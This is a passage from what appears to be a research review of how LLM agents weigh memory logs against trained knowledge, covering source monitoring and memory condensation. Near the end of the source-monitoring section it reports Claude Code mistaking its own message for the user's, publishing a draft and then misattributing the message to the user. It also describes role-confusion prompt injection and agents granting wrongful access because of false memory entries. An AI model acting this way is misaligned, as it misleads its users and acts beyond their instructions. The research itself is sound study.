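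A defender can answer that the claim compares place in the prompt with only one difference in content, between describing an event and stating a fact, and that a false argument is not what makes a memory episodic. This reply saves the prediction but makes it harder to test, because events and facts also tend to differ in other ways that influence models. A record of an event usually names a speaker and often gives a reason. In Ni's experiment, attributing the note to the session organiser or a professor, rather than another participant, raised errors by about 10 points without the argument and about 25 with it. Confident wording raised them by 16 and 27 points respectively, compared with hedged wording. Rewriting "Dana wants PDFs" as "The finance director insisted on PDFs because the auditors had complained" turns a fact into an event, but it also adds an authority, a firm tone and an argument.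 An experimenter would need to hold these constant before attributing any difference in results to the kind of memory.

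## Which the agent follows when its log contradicts its training

Ni's false notes contradicted answers that the model otherwise got right, so they also created a conflict between text in the context window and the trained weights. Many researchers have used such conflicts to study which source a model follows. They ask a question with nothing else in the window, ask it again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. If models nearly always followed one source, that would be the clearest evidence that an agent treats its log and its weights differently.

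Models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so finding out what a model answers unaided takes some care. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count an answer as the model's own belief only if the model gives it under several wordings and also rejects the alternative.

Early results differed widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. When only the name changes, the rest of the passage still fits the old name, which makes the new one less believable. The paper did not test this explanation directly, but if it is correct, neither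 figure measures a general preference for text or for training.

### Weighing the two sources

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe the choice as a weighted sum. Let $s_{\text{weights}}(y)$ be the model's score for answer $y$ without the passage, and $s_{\text{text}}(y)$ its score with the passage in view. The model gives the answer with the highest value of

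$$\lambda\, s_{\text{weights}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{text}}(y)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the trust the model places in its training. It tends to be high for familiar subjects and low for obscure ones.

Suppose an agent's log contains two false entries. One says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the other names the wrong director for a little-known film. All the numbers here are invented:

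| Question | Answer | Score from weights | Score with entry | $\lambda$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (trained) | 8 | 4 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| | Sydney (log) | 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Director of the film | Right name (trained) | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| | Wrong name (log) | 3 | 7 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The agent keeps Canberra but gives the wrong director. Familiarity helps the trained answer in two ways. The model starts with a bigger margin between the two answers (5 points for Canberra, 1 for the director), and it also gives that margin more weight. On the Canberra question, the log's answer, Sydney, leads by 3 points once the model has read the entry, so the agent would switch to Sydney if $\lambda$ fell below $3/8$.

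The formula is a convenient summary, but it does not describe two separate stores. The model computes $s_{\text{text}}$ with the same weights, so that score already reflects its training. Researchers also cannot measure $\lambda$ directly, and if they adjusted it after every result, the formula could fit anything. The formula makes a prediction only when they measure familiarity independently of those results.

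Jeripity Venkata did this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. The false claim was a single confident sentence. In one test the model saw this sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn before it saw the sentence. A further test used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent:

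| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Familiarity mattered as the account predicts, but for most models only after they had committed to an answer. When given only the false sentence, every model except Llama accepted it nearly every time, even when it was about a famous subject. Models that accepted the sentence could still retain the trained answer. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini seldom repeated the false sentence when told to use their own knowledge, even though it was still in their context. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it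 essentially every time.

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that text changed models' answers less readily when a fact was disputed or changes over time than when it was fixed. This difference predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none, perhaps because facts such as who directed a film never change. If Augenstein's pattern holds for agents, they will most resist correction on facts that go out of date, such as who runs a company, which are the facts a log is most useful for correcting.

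### What the task calls for

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and five small open-weight models on five tasks while keeping the underlying conflict the same. The tasks were copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from the model's own knowledge, reporting both views, and answering from two passages that disagree. The researchers also varied how believable the contradiction was. If a model answers that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

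Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge made almost no difference to copying, which doesn't require judging what is true. It lowered scores on the other tasks, even when the instructions specified which source to use. When answering from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. The model therefore kept to its own knowledge more often when the contradiction was less plausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this ordering.

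GPT-5.5 resisted much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, which used a similar instruction, but it was given only one sentence and a warning about errors. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and they took their plausible contradictions from questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that gives way on such a question may not have accepted anything absurd, even though it disobeyed the instruction.

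They also found that repeating a passage strengthened its influence about as much as adding an explanation did, or more. This could affect an agent whose user says the same thing in a dozen sessions, because retrieval may fetch several of those entries together.

Further training can make a model less likely to follow wrong information in its context. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could answer correctly unaided. The model scored between 86% and 94% when given correct passages, but only between 20% and 32% when given wrong ones. Training it to recognise when its own knowledge was reliable raised accuracy with wrong passages by an average of about 23% over standard reinforcement learning.

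These results rule out a fixed preference for either source, since the same model can follow a sentence almost always or almost never, depending on its instructions. When an agent's log contradicts its weights, its standing instructions may therefore affect which one it follows more than anything about the log does.

### A single control inside the model

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for this choice in the internal states of four small open-weight models. They asked each model questions it could answer reliably, once alone and once with a false passage that changed its answer. At a single layer, they subtracted the average activations with the passage from the average without it to get a direction, much as Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis. When a new passage contradicted a model's training, adding a multiple of this direction pushed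 the model towards its trained answer, and subtracting one pushed it towards the passage. On one set of conflicts, adding it raised the share of trained answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B.

The same direction, learned from these short factual conflicts, also affected performance on tasks with retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules. Pushing the models towards the text raised Llama's score on LoCoMo's questions about past conversations from 8.5 to 13.2, and Qwen3 8B's score on a related test from 28.2 to 45.4. Most other gains were smaller. This somewhat supports the view that an agent reads its log, since a model seems to use an old conversation in much the same way as a web page.

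The log and the weights can be separate stores even though a single direction shifts the balance between supplied and trained knowledge, just as one lever on a mixer tap controls hot and cold water from separate pipes. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful control rather than a complete mechanism.

Evidence about the model's internal pathways has to come from damage, as it did with amnesia. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports an experiment that scrambled one component of Qwen3-8B's internal states in four of its layers. The share of cases in which the model favoured the passage's answer fell from 88% to 37% on one set of conflicts and from 98% to 85% on another. On questions without a passage, the model still favoured the right answer at least 94% of the time. The model therefore needs something to use supplied text that it does not need to recall trained facts.

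This dissociation runs in only one direction, so the objection about the sprained ankle applies. The questions without a passage may simply have been easier, since they needed only a yes or no and the model answered them almost perfectly. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if a second kind of damage impaired trained recall but left the use of passages intact.

### Beliefs from training and beliefs from text

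In the studies described so far, the weights held true answers and the text held false ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead put the same false claims in the weights or in the text. They tested 24 claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. To put a claim in the weights, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took it for granted, then trained the model on these and as many ordinary web pages. To supply it as text, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one.

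The two methods had similar effects in ordinary use. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models given such claims by either method applied them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Testing an agent only on everyday tasks could therefore easily show no difference between the stores.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", asked them to reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on a claim mostly held to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, while models that had the claim only in the prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning did not weaken the trained beliefs of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. In one case, it noted that 350°F was common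 advice but still settled on 450°F.

Beliefs instilled by training were generally fragile when they contradicted basic science, but beliefs about invented recent events held up well. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

One explanation is that the prompted model still has the true answer in its weights. When challenged, it may rely less on the prompt and return to that answer. Training on thousands of documents would weaken or outweigh the old answer, making the model less likely to return to it. But one model saw the claim in 40,000 documents and the other saw it in one prompt, so the result shows only that heavy training has a stronger effect than a single persuasive text. It leaves open how training on one conversation would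 compare with one log entry.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe facts stated in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a system prompt that stated its fact in a marked slot. They then put new facts in the slot. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on it and did not mention the prompt as its source.

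By this measure, the original model believed the fact 9% of the time on simple questions. It often answered as if the fact were true but nearly always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the internal states when the model processed a false fact from the prompt. After training, these words rarely appeared for facts in the slot.

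Even so, the models abandoned these beliefs when challenged more often than models trained on the particular fact abandoned theirs. Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. The reward also makes the results harder to interpret, because the researchers trained against much the same measure they used to detect belief.

Training therefore partly determines how far a model treats text as its own knowledge. The contrast that Slocum and colleagues found applies to models as developers currently train them, and a developer could train an agent to hold more firmly to the contents of its log. That would help if the log was accurate but do harm if an attacker had written in it.

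### The same claim under different labels

Nearly all this work uses documents with false claims about cities, films or physics. An agent's log mostly holds things that training never covered, such as a user's allergies or last Tuesday's decision, so the model has usually learned nothing that conflicts with them. Augenstein also reports that artificial test sets exaggerate how often retrieved text conflicts with a model's knowledge and how often models reject that text. Direct contradictions between an agent's log and its training may be fairly rare in practice.

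When a log does contradict training, it would help to know whether the model is more likely to accept a claim from its own log than from other text. A clean test would present the same false claim as a saved memory, as a statement by the user and as a document, keeping everything else the same. Two of these experiments come close to this test, but none does exactly this.

Jeripity Venkata compared two ways of reminding a model of its earlier answer before showing it the false sentence. In one, the user's message quoted the answer after "You said". In the other, the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own previous turn, and the false sentence came with a warning that a new source disagreed. GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence in 98.2% of cases with the quotation and 84.0% with its own turn. DeepSeek's rate fell from 80.2% to 53.4%, while Gemini's and Llama's hardly changed.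 The drops could mean that some models defend what they have said themselves more than what a user says they said. The warning could also explain them, especially as Ni found almost no advantage for a model's own earlier solution.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, compared memory with plain text more directly by giving Qwen-3 8B facts that contradicted its training, either in the format of a memory system or as a short block of context. For each format, they found the direction in which the facts moved a group of internal features near the end of the network. The two directions were similar but distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.736, compared with 0.942 for two halves of the same data. Adding the memory direction shifted the score gap between the two answers by 2.30 when the facts appeared as memory, and by 1.02 the opposite way when they appeared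 as plain context.

Presenting text as memory changes how a model processes it. The features involved exist in the model before anyone connects it to a memory system, and Mao and colleagues conclude that memory prompts use general machinery for relying on supplied text. This fits the diary argument's prediction that any special treatment comes from the label. The experiment does not establish whether the memory format makes a model believe the facts more often, and the two formats differed in more than one word.

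### When the log contradicts itself

Entries in a log can also disagree with each other, and trained knowledge can seldom decide between them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark built from 541 such conflicts in the lives of 40 invented people. In 193 of them, the right choice depends on circumstances that the request leaves out, such as where a colleague is working when the user wants to reach him. In 121, the user keeps changing, for instance by adopting a sleep schedule, dropping it and trying again. In the other 227, sources disagree. For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim, and the memories contain both a written policy and an unconfirmed spoken exception.

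There is no single right answer, so two judge models scored how well each reply handled the conflict. They gave up to 4 points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the memories. Yang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all averaged below 15 out of 20, even when given all the relevant memories.

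The models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting sensibly on it. When users kept changing, replies scored about 3.5 for faithfulness but only 0.65 to 1.03 for confidence and 0.65 to 0.69 for asking questions. A typical reply accurately recounted how the user had started and abandoned a routine, then recommended a fixed routine as if this one would last. The log had supplied the correct particulars, but the model's general way of handling uncertainty was faulty. On the view that logs are episodic memory, that sort of disposition belongs to the weights.

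Simple rules don't solve the problem. Following the majority of entries produces a tie in 28% of the conflicts that depend on circumstances, and following the latest entry assumes that the user has stopped changing. Yang and colleagues had more success with a procedure in which the model chooses an action before writing its reply. It might ask a question, check a source or suggest a trial that the user can easily reverse. The procedure clearly improved Claude Sonnet 5's handling of conflicts but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score about the same.

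An agent can also fail because its memory system has already removed the conflict. When four systems extracted memories from full conversations, Letta kept the whole conflict visible in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The other three systems often kept facts on the right topic but lost the date, source or circumstances that explained why the facts disagreed. When the whole conflict survived, the models noticed and explained it about equally well whichever system supplied the memories.

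## Whether an agent can tell where a stored item came from

A developer could tell an agent to trust its log for facts about the user's life and its training for facts about medicine. The agent can follow this rule only if it can tell whether an item came from the log or from training. It also has to distinguish what the user said from what it suggested itself, since its own earlier guess is poor evidence about, for example, the user's allergies. Psychologists call this ability in people source monitoring.

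### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that later studies build on, in which people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories carry no label recording it. *Monitoring what is real* lists the kinds of clue they use: time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures probably heard it on the radio.

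Reality monitoring is the part of this ability that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. A man in bed may wonder whether he locked the back door or only thought about it. If he remembers the cold key in his hand, he probably locked it. According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, real perceptions include more and stronger sensory details, while imagining leaves more traces of mental effort. People still make mistakes, because a vividly imagined key can also feel cold.

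Amnesia can produce a more extreme failure. In 1911, Édouard Claparède read a story to an amnesic woman. A few minutes later she recalled some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read to her and said the idea had passed through her mind by chance. K.C. likewise learned his joke definitions without knowing where they came from.

Healthy people also forget where they learned things, so Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, tested whether patients with severe memory disorders make a different kind of error. Eight patients each sat between two experimenters, who asked questions such as "What job did Bob Hope's father have?" and supplied the answer ("fireman"). The experimenters had invented these answers, so a patient could have learned them only in that room. After one or four other questions, an experimenter asked again, and a patient who answered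 correctly had to say how they knew. The experimenters also asked easy questions about real facts, such as what Al Capone did, which made "from a newspaper" a plausible reply.

The patients recalled about 30% of the invented answers. Healthy people found this version far too easy, so university students heard a longer list and took the test after 20 minutes or a week. After a week they recalled 31%, which made their memory for the answers about as weak as the patients'. The table shows where each group thought its correct answers had come from, in percent:

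| | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after seconds or minutes | 37 | 24 | 39 |
| Students, after a week | 58 | 36 | 6 |

Schacter and colleagues call the error in the middle column source forgetting and the one in the last column source amnesia. Waiting a week instead of 20 minutes raised the students' source forgetting from 12% to 36%, but their source amnesia only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A generally faint memory therefore doesn't explain the patients' source amnesia. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, then said she had read it in a newspaper. More often, patients said they had guessed or worked it out.

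The rate of source amnesia ranged from 6% to 100% across the eight patients. It was higher in those who did badly on tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. Four other patients without a severe memory disorder did equally badly on one of those tests but showed no source amnesia.

### Own words and supplied words

A model's trained knowledge resembles that of a person with source amnesia, because the weights keep no usable record of which text a fact came from. Text in the context window, however, keeps its exact wording, and the software marks each message with a role, so a model could in principle look up who supplied a word instead of inferring it.

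Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish words they were given from words they made up, using word pairs from a study of human reality monitoring. They ran six open-weight models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4, which combines 16 expert networks. In half the trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. In the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to make one up. The model then judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

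In the first experiment, the model made this judgement either in the same reply as the word or a few turns later in the same exchange. Every model identified its own words 100% of the time. This is limited evidence that the models could tell where a word came from, because most of them leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on its own words.

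Models made more errors on supplied words, mainly because they sometimes failed to copy them. Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63.2% of trials when it did everything in one reply. If a model replaces the supplied word with another, it is arguably correct to label the new word as its own. But miscopying doesn't explain all the errors. When the steps were spread over four turns, the same model miscopied only 10.4% of the words, yet it judged the source correctly for just 53.5% of those it had copied correctly.

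The second experiment added a delay. The model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then judged the source of each second word. In half the runs, each new trial began with feedback on the previous one. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

| | Supplied words | Own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 | 57.4 |
| Feedback | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

As a group, the models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their 76.3% accuracy on supplied words mostly reflects a tendency to answer "external" after the delay. This tendency was strongest in the lower-precision Gemma 3 27B, which got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. On these word pairs, people also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they perceived, though the cause may be different.

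Ranjan and colleagues separate this habit from real discrimination with a standard measure:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that a model labels as its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it wrongly labels as its own, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model labels 40% of each kind as its own, $d'$ is 0, even though it classifies 60% of the supplied words correctly. A model that classifies 84% of each kind correctly has a $d'$ of about 2.

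Without feedback, most of the models had a $d'$ near 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20, so not every model fails after the delay. Llama 4 has more parameters in total but did no better than the small models on several measures. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that performance depends on the size of the expert networks a model uses at one time, but six models from two families are too few to establish this.

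### What feedback did

The feedback indicated whether a model's judgement was right but not why. It raised accuracy on the models' own words by 18 points and lowered accuracy on supplied words by 20, so on average it shifted the models' answers toward one source without making them better at telling the sources apart. It also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7.

The models reacted very differently, however. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B improved to a $d'$ of 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95. A score near 0 would have meant that Gemma was guessing, but a clearly negative one means that it tended to label its own words as supplied and supplied words as its own. Its answers still carried information about the source, since reversing them would have made most of them correct. The experiment recorded only behaviour, so it doesn't explain why feedback led Gemma to swap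 the two sources.

Feedback also made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In the runs with 10 pairs and feedback, Llama 3.3 70B was more confident in a randomly chosen correct judgement than in a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 34% of the time, where chance is 50%. This was partly because its confidence differed between its own words and supplied ones. Within the supplied words alone, its confidence became more informative. Across all six models, confidence after the delay depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. A developer who told such an agent to check with the user whenever it reported low confidence in a source would catch few of its mistakes.

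These results bear only indirectly on agents with a log, because the software retrieved nothing from storage. The word pairs were in the same conversation, so a model could have found the answer by checking whether the second word had been blank. A person with the transcript would make almost no mistakes. If the pairs were still in the context window, the models erred because they failed to consult the text, which is unlike human forgetting. But Ranjan and colleagues left the context window at their software's default length and don't report whether every conversation fitted. If the early pairs no longer fitted, the model would have had to guess. The models are also small or mid-sized by current standards, and single words give fewer clues than a conversation does.

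### Tests on stronger models

Other researchers write part of a model's reply themselves, a method called prefilling, and check whether the model accepts it as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on several Claude models. When the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" in Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model called it an accident in its next turn. When they repeated the test and added the internal pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

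Opus 4.1 therefore used its own earlier internal state as well as the text. It compared the word with that state, much as people use traces of mental work to recognise their own ideas. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in some other models.

An agent reading its log would usually lack this clue, because a few retrieved passages don't restore the state the model was in when it wrote them. If the developer has since replaced the model, even the complete conversation wouldn't restore that state.

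Stored text keeps its style, which is a clue to where it came from. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with assistant training recognise and react to text they generated themselves. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was told that researchers might have written the start of its answer and was asked to look for unnatural phrasing or an abrupt change of voice. Using style in this way is close to what Johnson's framework describes in people. But an agent can't use style to tell its own remarks from those of another copy of the same model.

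The wording of the question also matters. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers eight models, used several wordings. One warned the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier turns, while another just asked whether it had written every word. A warning could lead a model to report tampering even in genuine text, so the paper uses balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on genuine text and on altered text. A model that always reported tampering would score 50%.

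Users have also reported agents confusing who wrote a message during ordinary work. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, treated its own messages as the user's. In one, first described in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer asked the agent to list the worst typos in a draft. It listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When he asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" Young reports on the forum LessWrong that, during long unattended runs, Claude Code wrote messages labelled as coming from a human, then changed how it monitored a job because of them.

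These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. Dwyer first blamed the surrounding software for mislabelling the model's messages. Other people then reported similar trouble with other models and interfaces, often as a conversation neared the limit of the context window, so the model may also be at fault. The two faults need different remedies. If the software mislabelled the message, the model was right to follow the label and engineers have to correct the software, but if the label was correct, the model failed to follow it.

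### What a source label can and cannot repair

Unlike human memory on Johnson's account, software can store an entry together with who said it, when, and in which session, so nobody has to infer the source later.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* that agents make source-monitoring errors because most systems store quotations, inferences and summaries as the same kind of text. They build a memory system, MEMIR, on this idea. Suppose a user named Joanna mentions the same script three times, first as her first screenplay, then as a project and later as a recent piece of work. An agent that searches its memory to find how many screenplays she has written may count that script more than once.

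MEMIR separates word-for-word excerpts from the claims that a model derives from them, and from clues such as names and dates that only help with searching. If $S$ is the set of excerpts and $\text{sup}(a)$ is the set of excerpts that support a claim $a$, every claim must satisfy

$$\varnothing \neq \text{sup}(a) \subseteq S$$

Each claim has to point to at least one excerpt. When retrieval finds an excerpt or a clue, the software follows its links to a claim and discards any excerpt or clue that has no linked claim. The model that writes the answer receives the claims with their evidence and is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't cover the question.

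On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini, and the best of five other systems averaged 40.7. On questions the agent should decline to answer, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the next best system scored 25.0. On contradictions, it scored 32.3, compared with 20.6. These are clear gains from a low starting point, but a judge model scored MEMIR below several other systems on LoCoMo questions that combine several pieces of information. MEMIR also searches and ranks entries differently from the other systems, so the labels may not account for all the gains. Jin and colleagues measured the quality of answers and did not ask the model where its facts came from.

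A source label can also be wrong when it is first stored. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that several people use, describes systems in homes, care settings and shared cars that attached one person's history to another. Some voice assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the main user. If that speaker's words were stored as "said by the user", the label would be false, and a model that relied on it completely would repeat the error.

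Even a correct label helps only if it affects how the model treats the text. Zhu and colleagues found that changing one word before a false answer could determine whether GPT-5.5 adopted it, so models do respond to labels. But they also respond to style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that text written in the style of a model's private reasoning was represented internally as the model's own reasoning, even when it was labeled as the user's. An attacker can exploit this weakness, and summarizing a stored item can remove its label altogether.

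Enforcing a rule in software is safer than relying on the model to use a label. If an agent must never make a payment based on its own inference, the software can check the recorded source and block the payment, regardless of how the model treats the stored item. However, software can't make this kind of check for most of what an agent writes.

An agent that knows where its stored items came from must still decide which source to believe. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that attaches citations to its answers, but leaves to future work how to choose between conflicting versions of a fact and when to ask the user instead. Even a correct label such as "said by the user" doesn't establish that a statement is reliable, because a user may be the best authority on their own diet but a poor one on drug interactions.

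To test source monitoring in agents directly, an experimenter could store remarks by the user, guesses by the agent and passages from documents, then retrieve them in a new session and ask the agent where each came from. They would repeat the test with correct source labels, with no labels and with swapped labels. If the agent did equally well with correct labels and with none, it would be relying on content or style. If its answers followed the swapped labels, it would be relying only on the labels.

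Labels help least with the main distinction, whether an item came from the log or the weights, because nobody can attach a label to a fact learned in training. If no log entry supports an answer, the agent can sometimes infer that the answer came from training or that the model made it up. This fails when the same fact is in both the log and the weights, since finding the entry doesn't show that the model used it. An experimenter can test whether the answer depended on the entry by deleting the entry and asking again, but the agent can't run that test on itself while it is answering.

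## What happens when conversations are condensed into facts

A source label is easiest to lose when a system rewrites a conversation as a general statement. This rewriting also turns an episodic memory into a semantic one, because the new statement no longer mentions the occasion it came from. Human memories also lose detail over the years, and psychologists disagree about whether the original record is still needed afterwards.

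### Two theories of how human memories age

In standard consolidation theory, the hippocampus at first holds together the parts of a memory that lie in the cortex. Time and replay strengthen the connections within the cortex until the person can recall the memory without the hippocampus. Like complementary learning systems theory, this account explains why damage to the hippocampus tends to spare older memories. Estimates of how far back the loss extends range from 3 to 11 years. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, point out that the theory also assumes a memory keeps its detail once it no longer depends on the hippocampus.

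Nadel and Moscovitch's multiple trace theory denies this. It holds that detailed recollection of an event always needs the hippocampus, however old the event is, while general knowledge can persist without it. According to *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, hippocampal damage may leave only a "semanticized" residue that contains the facts but not their context. K.C.'s knowledge that his brother had drowned looks like such a residue, though his injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus.

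Moscovitch and Gilboa cite patients who lost detailed memories from throughout their lives, and scans in which the hippocampus was active when people recalled both recent and old events. One of them helped create the theory they are defending, and Squire and his colleagues interpret the evidence differently. *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation* (Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues, 2024) reassessed published cases of amnesia after severe trauma. More than half did not fit the standard account, but some did, and the pattern depended on which part of the brain was damaged.

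According to the standard theory, a person can lose the original record without harm once the transfer is complete, while multiple trace theory holds that some detail is always lost with it. The standard theory assumes that the cortex ends up with the same detailed memory. An extracted fact is far shorter than the conversation it came from, so the theory doesn't justify deleting old conversations after extracting facts from them.

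### How an agent condenses a conversation

Software usually condenses a conversation according to a fixed rule, such as when the context window is nearly full, when a session ends, or after a set number of messages. The system used in *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) condenses every 40 turns and keeps only the latest five word for word. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, extracted facts from every turn.

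A model then receives the conversation with instructions about what to keep, which vary widely. The prompt in *PSD* (2026) asks for at most five facts per segment, forbids copying the text, and excludes the date of the conversation. *CIG* (2026) deliberately removes hedges such as "perhaps", but keeps the speaker and the turn number. *ContextFact* (2026) tells the model to preserve wording, negation and uncertainty, and never to turn a plan into a completed action. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) uses two steps. The first labels each statement as certain or speculative and records its source turns. The second merges the statements into general knowledge and excludes speculation, so a tentative remark should drop out unless the model mistakes it for a fact.

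Finally, the software updates the store. When a new fact contradicts an old entry, some systems overwrite it. Edogun and colleagues' system marks the old entry as no longer valid and keeps it in a searchable archive.

Suppose that on Tuesday 2 June 2026 a user named Priya tells her assistant, "Tom thinks the office might be closed next Friday. He heard it from the caretaker, so I'll check." The remark could shrink like this:

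| Stored sentence | What a reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| On 2 June, Priya said Tom thinks the office might be closed on 12 June, and she will check | That the caretaker was Tom's source, and that "next Friday" could have meant 5 June |
| Tom thinks the office might be closed on 12 June | When Priya said so, and that she meant to check |
| The office might be closed on 12 June | Whose opinion it was |
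| The office is closed on 12 June | That anyone was unsure |

A model can also go straight from the remark to the last line, and an agent that reads only that line might cancel a delivery without asking. Du calls the gradual version "summarization drift", in which each pass drops rarely mentioned details and the next pass works only from the previous summary.

### What a lost "probably" does

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how much such wording matters to an agent that grants or denies access to a computer system. Alice was entitled only to view files, but the agent's memory described her as an administrator. The table shows the percentage of all requests that each model wrongly granted:

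| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the comparison between rows matters more than the figure. Naming the speaker made little difference to most models, while including a hedge made a large one. When condensing a conversation removes both, losing the hedge probably does more harm than losing the speaker's name.

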